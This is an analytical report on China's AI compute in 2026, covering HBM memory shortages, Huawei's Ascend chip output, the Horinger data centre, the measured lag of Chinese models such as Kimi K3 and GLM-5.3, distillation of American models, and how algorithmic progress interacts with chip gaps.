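CXMT is also starting to make the next version, HBM3E, with yields of 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, adds that the new memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation in tests. All of these yields come from unnamed sources, but the reports agree that most of CXMT's output is waste.

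CXMT has the money to expand, having made a profit of about $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from ordinary memory. But it has a reason to move slowly on HBM, because each wafer it uses for HBM is one it can't use for ordinary memory, which it sells at a gross margin of about 85%. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) concluded in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

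HBM is therefore the tightest limit on Chinese AI chips in 2026. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller Chinese designers have already raised their chip prices by 20 to 50% because of the shortage, and memory costs have made it harder for them to increase production.

### How foreign parts hide the shortage

Huawei's output is still growing despite the shortage, partly because of foreign parts it obtained earlier. Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before the US cut off the supply, and Epoch AI assumes 80% went to Huawei. Huawei also got about 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC through intermediaries, enough for about 800,000 of the older 910Bs and just over a million 910Cs, by SemiAnalysis' count.

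The table shows how Epoch AI thinks Huawei will reach 1.5 million chips in 2026. The last column follows from each chip's speed.

| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, and not HBM | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

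Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. Foreign memory accounts for about two-fifths of the computing power, and the stockpile should run out during 2026.

Half the chips use no HBM. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own low-cost HBM, but a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. Epoch AI infers that it is more like the memory in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. As a result, the 950PR has half the bandwidth of the 910C, so if Huawei used this memory in every chip, most of them would be poor at training.

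The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are the least certain part of the estimate. If CXMT still can't produce HBM in volume, there may be far fewer. DeepSeek's reported order for 160,000 950DTs would alone take two-thirds of the 240,000.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Published estimates of Huawei's output differ partly because they count different chips. Hindustan Times reports that Huawei plans to produce 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million covers every Ascend model. Epoch AI converts that total to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia's total. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates, the figure reaches only 6%.

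In December 2025, McGuire similarly forecast that Huawei would produce less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 if it made a million chips, and about 4% if it made two million.

For 2028, Epoch AI gives a share of about 1%, but this assumes that Huawei can use only Chinese HBM. On that assumption its share in 2026 would be about 0.5%, so Huawei's position actually improves slightly. Epoch AI explains the gap by multiplying Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory:

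2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197 times as much computing power

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 99 times as much computing power

In this forecast, Huawei gets much more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by 2028, but Nvidia's chips deliver far more computing power per gigabyte. The slow processors that SMIC can make then limit Huawei as much as its HBM supply does.

The Institute for Progress estimates Chinese output at 1 to 2% of American output. This is consistent with the other figures because American output also includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

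Smuggled HBM could raise Huawei's output considerably. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. It also estimated that, under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028.

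### Why Chinese companies can still win the Chinese market

The investment bank UBS expects Chinese designers to supply 83% of China's AI chips in 2027 and 88% in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *瑞銀：陸AI晶片規模將暴衝 本土廠商明年市占率超過八成*. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI, because UBS measures the Chinese share of chips sold in China, which rises when imports fall even if Chinese factories make no more chips.

UBS forecasts that Chinese designers will ship 5.5 million chips in 2028. If those are 88% of the market, China will import only about 750,000. UBS still expects supply to be 20 to 30% below demand, because HBM and advanced factory capacity are scarce.

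The shares are also based on the number of chips, regardless of speed. UBS's figure of 5.5 million Chinese chips is close to the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell worldwide in 2026, but a single Nvidia B300 is several times as fast as an Ascend 950. Many of the Chinese chips will probably be small ones for inference.

Chinese designers' share of China's AI chip market rose from 41% in 2025 to about 64% in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC in 世界新聞網's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% from a year earlier to 678,000, and Huawei's nearly doubled to 572,000. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported in May that Jensen Huang had said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was zero. He may have meant only its most advanced chips, since IDC was still counting hundreds of thousands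 of others.

### The Horinger data centre

Huawei has a site in Horinger, a county in Inner Mongolia, that uses Chinese chips. In a study published on 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

Satellite images don't show chips, so Epoch AI worked from the cooling equipment. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that the researchers counted and measured the cooling units on the buildings, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and worked out how much electricity the computers could use. They then estimated which chips Huawei could have installed by each date, based on its sales and the usual delay between selling a chip and putting it into use. They checked the result against the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230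 megawatts).

The images also helped show which buildings were running, because spinning fans leave coloured streaks in some satellite photographs and working cooling towers can give off visible vapour. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) concludes that three buildings were operating by August 2026, with 170 megawatts of power for their computers. They probably hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to raise the total to the equivalent of 104,000 H100s in December, and another to raise it to 141,000 in early 2028.

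The assumption about chip type is the weakest part of the estimate. Hindustan Times reports that Huawei has put many of its latest chips in Horinger, but Epoch AI's estimate includes no 950s before 2028. If some of the chips are 950s, the site's total computing power would change, since each 950 is slower than a 910C. Only a very large error would bring the site anywhere near Colossus 2.

Horinger is still large compared with the training runs that Chinese labs have disclosed. At 20% utilisation, a deliberately low assumption for Ascend chips, its 81,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is nearly 13 times the estimated pre-training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A lab would need the whole site for those three months and would have to spread a single training run across all three buildings.

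Electricity doesn't seem to be holding the site back. Xataka cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so a Chinese data centre would have about 40% of the computing power of an Nvidia-equipped one with the same power supply. China can offset that by building more power stations, but it doesn't have enough chips to fill the data centres.

### Software and the other Chinese designers

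Huawei's chips are also harder to use than Nvidia's. Developers have spent almost two decades writing and correcting software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is over ten years younger, and Blablová and Rahman reported complaints about bugs, crashes and poor documentation. Huawei sends its own engineers to help large customers move their code, but it still failed to get an earlier DeepSeek training run working.

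Huawei's CANN software should get better as more labs use it, because each one finds faults that Huawei can fix. Huawei has released much of CANN for others to inspect and improve. It also changed the design of the Ascend 950 to support CUDA's style of programming.

Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, had 7% of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, and Cambricon had 5%. Alibaba can design chips for its own models, while Cambricon works closely with China's big cloud companies. These designers give Chinese labs more choice, but their chips need the same scarce HBM as Huawei's. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other designers grow.

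### Whether the controls speed up self-sufficiency

Many people in the industry think American export controls have helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Nvidia met about 90% of China's demand for AI chips until 2023. According to tportal, Bernstein analyst Qingyuan Lin joked that the US had done more for China's chip industry than the Chinese government had. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, which would give it more money for research and factories.

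It's hard to know how much of the growth the controls caused. The Chinese government has steered companies towards Chinese chips even when they could buy American ones, such as the H20 and H200. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, said in a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times that China's leaders had already decided not to depend on technology from democratic countries. If he is right, selling China more Nvidia chips wouldn't have stopped Huawei, although it might have slowed the company by taking some of its customers.

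The argument also treats export controls as a single policy. Controls on Nvidia's chips push customers towards Huawei, but controls on chipmaking machines and HBM limit how much Huawei can make. While those limits hold, much of the extra demand leads to higher prices and longer waits. McGuire takes Huawei's small output as evidence that the controls are working. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter controls could make Chinese companies take chip development more seriously, but she doesn't expect quick results.

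So far the export controls seem to have sped up the switch to Chinese chips much more than they have sped up chip production in China. That could change in the 2030s, because Huawei plans to start stacking layers of circuits in its Ascend chips in 2030, which would fit in more transistors without EUV. Epoch AI notes that China has strong packaging companies and can still import many of the tools for this. Huawei is trying the method on phone chips first, because they are small and run cool. AI chips are several times larger and run much hotter, and nobody yet knows whether Huawei can stack their layers without ruining most of the chips.

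## Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and how far Chinese models trail

Chinese labs have far fewer chips than American ones, yet Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, came close to the best American models in some tests. Estimates of how far Chinese models trail range from a couple of weeks to ten months, depending on what people test and how they measure the gap.

### The two models

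Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, launched K3 on 16 July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) puts the model's size at 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Like DeepSeek's models, K3 is a mixture of experts, and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Moonshot estimates that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, its 2025 model, because of changes to the design, data and training.

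In its launch post for K3, Moonshot doesn't say how many parameters the model uses per token or how much text it was trained on, so we can't estimate its training compute from the post as we can for V3. Moonshot also doesn't name the training chips in the post. It trained K2 on Nvidia's H800s, according to InfoQ (2025). Epoch AI estimates that K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for OpenAI's GPT-5. In October Moonshot released an update to K3, K3.1 Pro, and even less is public about its training.

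GLM-5.3 came out in mid-August. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, from June. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the lab attributes every improvement to post-training. This approach makes sense when chips are scarce, because the lab doesn't have to repeat pre-training, though post-training on this scale still takes a lot of compute. The new model was much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the improvement was larger than Z.ai had expected. Z.ai so held back the weights for further safety tests, which it expected to take two weeks, according to TechNode (2026).

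There is little public evidence about the hardware behind GLM-5.3. Hindustan Times reported in November that China's top labs still relied on Nvidia's chips for their flagship models, especially in the early stages of training.

### Moonshot's service limits

Moonshot also struggled to find enough computing power to run K3 for its customers. It suspended new subscriptions shortly after the July release. In October it apologised for limiting usage after releasing K3.1 Pro.

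K3 is so large that serving it takes many chips. Moonshot stores most of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters as 4-bit numbers, so together they take up about 1.4 terabytes. That would fill the memory of ten H200s, leaving no room for users' conversations. Moonshot recommends running the model on systems of at least 64 chips.

The usage limits show that demand exceeded Moonshot's capacity, but not that its capacity was small. Anthropic, which had far more chips, also had to limit usage in early 2026 until it rented Colossus 1. Moonshot was limiting usage again in October, so it apparently found no similar quick fix. Other companies can serve K3 because its weights are public, which helps users but doesn't give Moonshot the subscription income it had to turn away.

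### How to calculate a lag

Evaluators measure the lag in months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and working out how long ago an American model first passed its score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The best American models had scored about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The lag on the day of K2.6's release was therefore

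18 November 2025 to 20 April 2026 = 153 days, or about 5 months

One could also reasonably measure the gap from the day an American lab first reached roughly K2.6's level. K2.6 narrowly beat GPT-5, which OpenAI had released on 7 August 2025, so this method gives a gap of more than eight months. Epoch AI gets a smaller number because it counts from the day American labs surpassed that level.

The lag also grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. With no new release, K2.6's five-month lag would have reached six months by 20 May. Epoch AI averages the lag over all the days in a period, so the result doesn't depend on whether someone measures just before or after a launch. The scores are uncertain too. K2.6's range of 148.4 to 159.3 covers the scores of all the leading American models available at the time, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

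### The estimates side by side

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025. The shortest gap was four months and the longest was 14, which ended in May 2024 when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI instead compared open-weight models with closed ones and found an average gap of four months.

Two government bodies run their own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind in May. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. NDTV's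 *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports this figure but presents it as a general gap.

Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 has also been reported as broader than it is. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* describes a gap "in intelligence" of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured only cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

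Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions the evaluator keeps secret. His results appear in an Economist article that Hindustan Times republished as *China is having another AI moment*.

| Evaluator | Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average |
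| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Tveit Ihle | Chinese and American models, public tests | Before GLM-5.2 | 4–6 months |
| Tveit Ihle | Chinese and American models, private tests | Before GLM-5.2 | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, overall | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | July 2026 | About 4 months |
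| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | Autumn 2026 | 6–7 months |

Artificial Analysis, a research firm, scores models but doesn't estimate how far behind they are in time. On its index in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 65 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any Chinese model, at 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models that scored between the two.

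### Why the estimates differ

How far Chinese models trail depends heavily on the task. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier, on all eight coding tests. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 also beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best American models of the time, in the evaluator Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see).

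K3 did much worse at hacking than the best American models. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), evaluators gave models 41 known flaws in a browser component and asked them to build attacks. The strongest American models gained the most serious kind of control in an average of 20 cases, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. These results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

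Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, argued after K3's release that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. That fairly describes some coding and general rankings in July, but not the cyber results. Moonshot itself wrote that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and was noticeably less pleasant to use.

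Training aimed at particular benchmarks probably explains some of the difference between results on public and private tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, a private test CAISI wrote that involves rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

PortBench may also just be harder. A test can't show which model is best when several score close to the maximum, and all the models CAISI tested scored above 94% on its three sets of school mathematics problems. But Tveit Ihle found the same pattern across Chinese models more generally, and he thinks their developers "teach to the test", perhaps without meaning to.

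American labs do it too. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, says it is standard practice in the industry for companies to buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. The article still judges GLM-5.3 to be probably narrower than Claude Fable or GPT Sol. A narrower model can still be very useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's business.

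Epoch AI's averages of seven months and four months measure different things, so they don't show that the lag fell. The seven-month figure compares countries, while the four-month figure compares open-weight models, including American ones, with closed models. The groups overlap heavily because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the methods differ too. For the four-month figure, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If it requires the open model to have the higher score, the average rises to six months. Epoch AI's earlier comparison of open and closed models, for January 2023 to October 2025, gave three months, so that gap had grown slightly.

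Four months also looks low given the difference in scores. Open models were 8 ECI points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by that much.

All these estimates leave out models that American labs haven't released. Epoch AI notes that the leading labs sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. If an American lab uses a model internally for three months before releasing it and a Chinese lab releases its own immediately, the real lag is three months longer than the measured one. Chinese labs can hold models back too, but this is harder for the smaller ones.

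### Whether the lag is growing

The lag seems to have shrunk until about July 2026. UK AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for V4-Pro to six for GLM-5.2, and K3 then did better than GLM-5.2 on the cyber tests.

Later evidence points the other way but is weaker. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, compared with the four months that CAISI's results imply for GLM-5.2 in the same field, but the two used different tests. On Artificial Analysis' index, Claude Fable 5 led GLM-5.2 by about 17% in June, and Fable 5.2 led K3.1 Pro by 38% in November. Some of that increase comes from Artificial Analysis changing its tests in between, because Chinese models did badly on some of the new ones, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up.

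Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could reach nine months. It starts from Mozilla's estimate of three to six months in September and guesses at the effects of export controls and American efforts to stop distillation.

The lag has probably stopped shrinking and may have started to grow, but the autumn figures are too few and too inconsistent to be sure. The rental rule can't have caused the change, because Moonshot and Z.ai released K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 before it took effect. The rule's effects should appear in the next models. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has postponed some releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

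### Distillation as a substitute for compute

A lab short of chips can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, and some sell tools that let customers do the same. The dispute is about Chinese labs distilling American models without permission.

Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to distil it. OpenAI also accused specific Chinese companies, while Google described similar activity without naming those responsible. In April 2026 the White House's science office accused foreign organisations, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) collects these allegations and argues for stronger action against the practice.

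Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. But CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that the country's AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". The accusations of distillation come from competitors, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind them. However, three American companies have made similar accusations, so they are probably at least partly true.

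Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the exchanges Anthropic counted contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Even the higher figure is about 1% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, but either figure is a lot for the later stages of training. Split equally among the three companies, the total comes to 50 billion to 133 billion tokens each, or 8 to 21 times what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 on worked examples.

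The chip time saved by not having to write those tokens is small. With V4-Pro as a stand-in for the American model, and two operations per parameter for each token, 400 billion tokens would take

2 × 49 billion × 400 billion ≈ 3.9×10²² FLOP

which is about 0.4% of V4-Pro's estimated pre-training compute. Claude is probably a larger model, but even ten times as much would be only 4%. The answers are valuable mainly because the weaker model couldn't have written them, or would have needed many attempts. The American lab has already paid for the experiments and training that made them possible. Distillation therefore saves a follower some of its research compute, though nobody knows how much.

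Distillation's effect on the lag is hard to measure, CNAS explains, because a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect either. Chinese models do better on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles, which could be because science and coding skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese labs put their limited compute into the skills that customers pay for.

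CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't keep using distillation if it didn't work. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but it doesn't show whether a lab saves two weeks or six months. Distillation alone keeps a lab behind, because the lab has to wait until the stronger model is available. The lab also still needs a capable base model, which takes a large training run, and chips to serve its users.

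### Defences since October

American labs have made distillation harder. Many hide their models' detailed reasoning, which is especially useful for training, and in October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against it. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek is having difficulty with these restrictions.

The defences will probably take time to have much effect. Chinese labs keep whatever they have already collected, and once one of them has trained an open-weight model on it, the others can freely learn from that model. But they will get less from each new American model, so the effect should grow as the frontier advances.

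The new defences and the rental rule arrived within weeks of each other, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much is due to losing access to chips and how much to losing access to American models' answers.

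## Whether better algorithms can make up for fewer chips

Labs need less computing power each year to match a given model's performance, because training methods and data keep improving. DeepSeek's savings on V3 are a well-known example. Some people conclude that a shortage of chips can't hold Chinese labs back for long. Others reply that American labs use the better methods too, and run them on more chips.

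### The argument for a lasting lag

The reply has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it.
2. A lab with many chips can use a more efficient method just as well as a lab with few.
3. So a better method raises both labs' effective compute by the same factor, and the gap between them stays the same. The lab with fewer chips reaches every level of capability, but later.

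*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of a gain in efficiency. The first is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more labs can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The second is that a given budget buys a better model, so by the time a smaller company can afford to match the biggest spender's earlier model, the biggest spender has a better one.

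We can calculate how long the smaller lab has to wait. Suppose the leader has k times as much compute as the follower, both labs' compute grows c-fold each year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls a-fold each year. After some number of years, the follower's larger fleet and better methods together make up for the original gap:

(a × c)^years = k

lag in years = ln k ÷ ln(a × c)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at about 5 times a year and algorithmic gains at roughly 2 to 6 times a year. With a tenfold compute advantage and a threefold algorithmic gain,

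ln 10 ÷ ln(3 × 5) ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months

With a sixfold gain, the lag is about 8 months.

This illustrative arithmetic assumes that both labs get new methods at the same time, spend the same share of their compute on the final run, and keep growing at the same steady rate. A tenfold gap is plausible, since Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5's training compute is less than a tenth of its speculative figure for GPT-5.

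The result is also close to Chinese models' average lag of seven months from 2023 to late 2025. That isn't strong confirmation, because the formula leaves out distillation and training aimed at benchmarks, which both shorten the measured lag.

### What happens when the gap in chips grows

A single loss of chips adds little to the lag because the formula uses a logarithm. If China lost all the computing power it rents abroad, its total would fall by 25 to 36%, depending on the estimate. For a lab that lost the same share, a tenfold gap would grow to between 13 and 16 times. At a threefold algorithmic gain, that would add only one or two months to the lag.

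Slower growth is much worse for the follower. Suppose the leader's compute grows fivefold each year and the follower's only 2.5-fold. The gap then doubles every year, and the formula has to use the follower's slower growth:

ln 10 ÷ ln(3 × 2.5) ≈ 1.14 years, or about 14 months

The lag then gets about four months longer each year. If the follower's compute didn't grow at all, the lag would start at 25 months and get almost 18 months longer each year. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how quickly Chinese supply can grow, so they may matter more in the long run than the loss of any particular batch of chips.

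The same arithmetic can also favour China. If American labs ran out of money or electricity and their compute stopped growing, a follower whose compute grew 2.5-fold a year would close a tenfold gap in two and a half years.

### How fast methods improve

The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain number in the formula. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. They looked only at pre-training.

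Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold with a different method. They took 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and gave each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score that together best predicted the results. They then compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, which share training methods but differ in size, to estimate how much extra compute helps when methods stay the same. They attributed the rest of the frontier's progress to better methods.

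The sixfold figure depends heavily on the choice of Llama generation. The first two generations give improvements of about fivefold and fourfold, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold.

Their scores also provide a way to calculate the lag without the algorithmic rate. On their scale, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points, and the frontier rises by 0.55 points a year. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods would therefore be about eight months behind. Estimates from the separate Llama generations run from 6 to 10 months, a much narrower range than for the algorithmic rate itself.

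MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI. Its researcher tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach each of several capability levels, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across the levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

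Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and gives a guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Lag with a tenfold gap and fivefold compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× | 10 months |
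| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | All training | 10× | 2–50× | 7 months |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–57× | 2–200× | 5–6 months |

Very large differences in the rates produce much smaller differences in the lags. Even if methods didn't improve at all, the follower would be 17 months behind, because its compute would still grow fivefold a year.

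All of these estimates have serious weaknesses. Labs rarely disclose their training compute, so researchers work with few models and rough figures. The 2024 estimate also assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

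The fivefold growth in compute is also uncertain. A writer for Epoch AI notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. If both labs' compute only doubled each year, the lag with a sixfold algorithmic gain would be 11 months instead of 8, because the follower would be adding chips more slowly.

### Why catching up is easier than leading

MIRI's estimate is higher partly because it measures catch-up, meaning how much less compute later labs need to match a known result. Forecasting the frontier instead requires an estimate of how far better methods would improve the best models. The catch-up rate is more relevant for a Chinese lab trying to match an American model.

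A follower can skip much of the leader's search and commit its chips with less risk of failure because it knows the result is possible. Distillation can further reduce the compute needed to catch up. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took about 3% as much compute to train, not counting the training of the original.

Some of the measured catch-up may not be real, because later models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks or to have seen their questions. The rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also varied by capability level, from about twofold to 30,000-fold. One commenter argued that Grok 3 and a large Llama model had inflated the result, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without those two models, the average rate fell from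 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold.

The critic and the author mostly agreed about what would happen next. The critic predicted that within a year a model would match the score of DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp with about a thirteenth of the training compute, and the author thought that was quite likely.

Better data probably accounts for a large part of the progress. At tenfold a year, methods would have become a million times as efficient in the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3, which seems far too much for changes in model design to explain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han (2026), reports an experiment comparing improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 with those in model design and training. Data contributed more, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered.

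This helps labs with few chips, because they can pay experts to write and check training examples, and filtering web pages takes far less computing than training a large model on them. But American labs can spend more on experts, and generating large amounts of synthetic data requires chips for inference.

### Gains that depend on scale

A better method may help the leading lab more than the lagging one, although the argument for a lasting lag assumes that it helps both equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much extra compute small language models needed when modern improvements were removed one at a time. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the tested changes made a small model 7.9 times as efficient as one built on the LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer. Multiplying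 the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements overlap.

The benefit of moving from LSTMs to transformers, by contrast, grew with the size of the training run. The researchers extrapolated from their small models to a typical large run of 2023, at 1.3×10²² FLOP, and estimated that transformers alone had made training 352 times as efficient. In 2022, DeepMind researchers worked out a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training text, which made training another 3.7 times as efficient. These two changes made up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

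Together, the improvements produced a 3,360-fold gain for the large run but only about a 20-fold gain for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. On average, each tenfold increase in compute raised the gain about 2.3-fold, so a lab with a tenth of the compute would get less than half as much benefit from the same methods.

The estimate for large runs is uncertain. The researchers' biggest model had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 run was more than 100,000 times as large as their LSTM experiments, so a small error in the trend would become a large error in the estimate. They also didn't test better data or reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise puts the transformer's benefit at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and describes methods that help only in larger models and have little effect, or even a harmful one, in small models.

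If gains depend on scale, some of the progress that researchers attribute to better methods comes from more compute. A lab whose compute didn't grow would then progress more slowly than the headline rates suggest. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a 20-fold gain over the 11 years is only 1.3-fold a year. Using that rate in the formula gives a lag of about 15 months.

That is too pessimistic for the leading Chinese labs, because they train at much larger scales. DeepSeek's V3 took about 250 times as much compute as the 2023 run in the estimate, so it already had the full benefit of transformers. Chinese labs would fall further behind only if the next important method helped mainly in runs larger than their chips allow, which nobody can know in advance.

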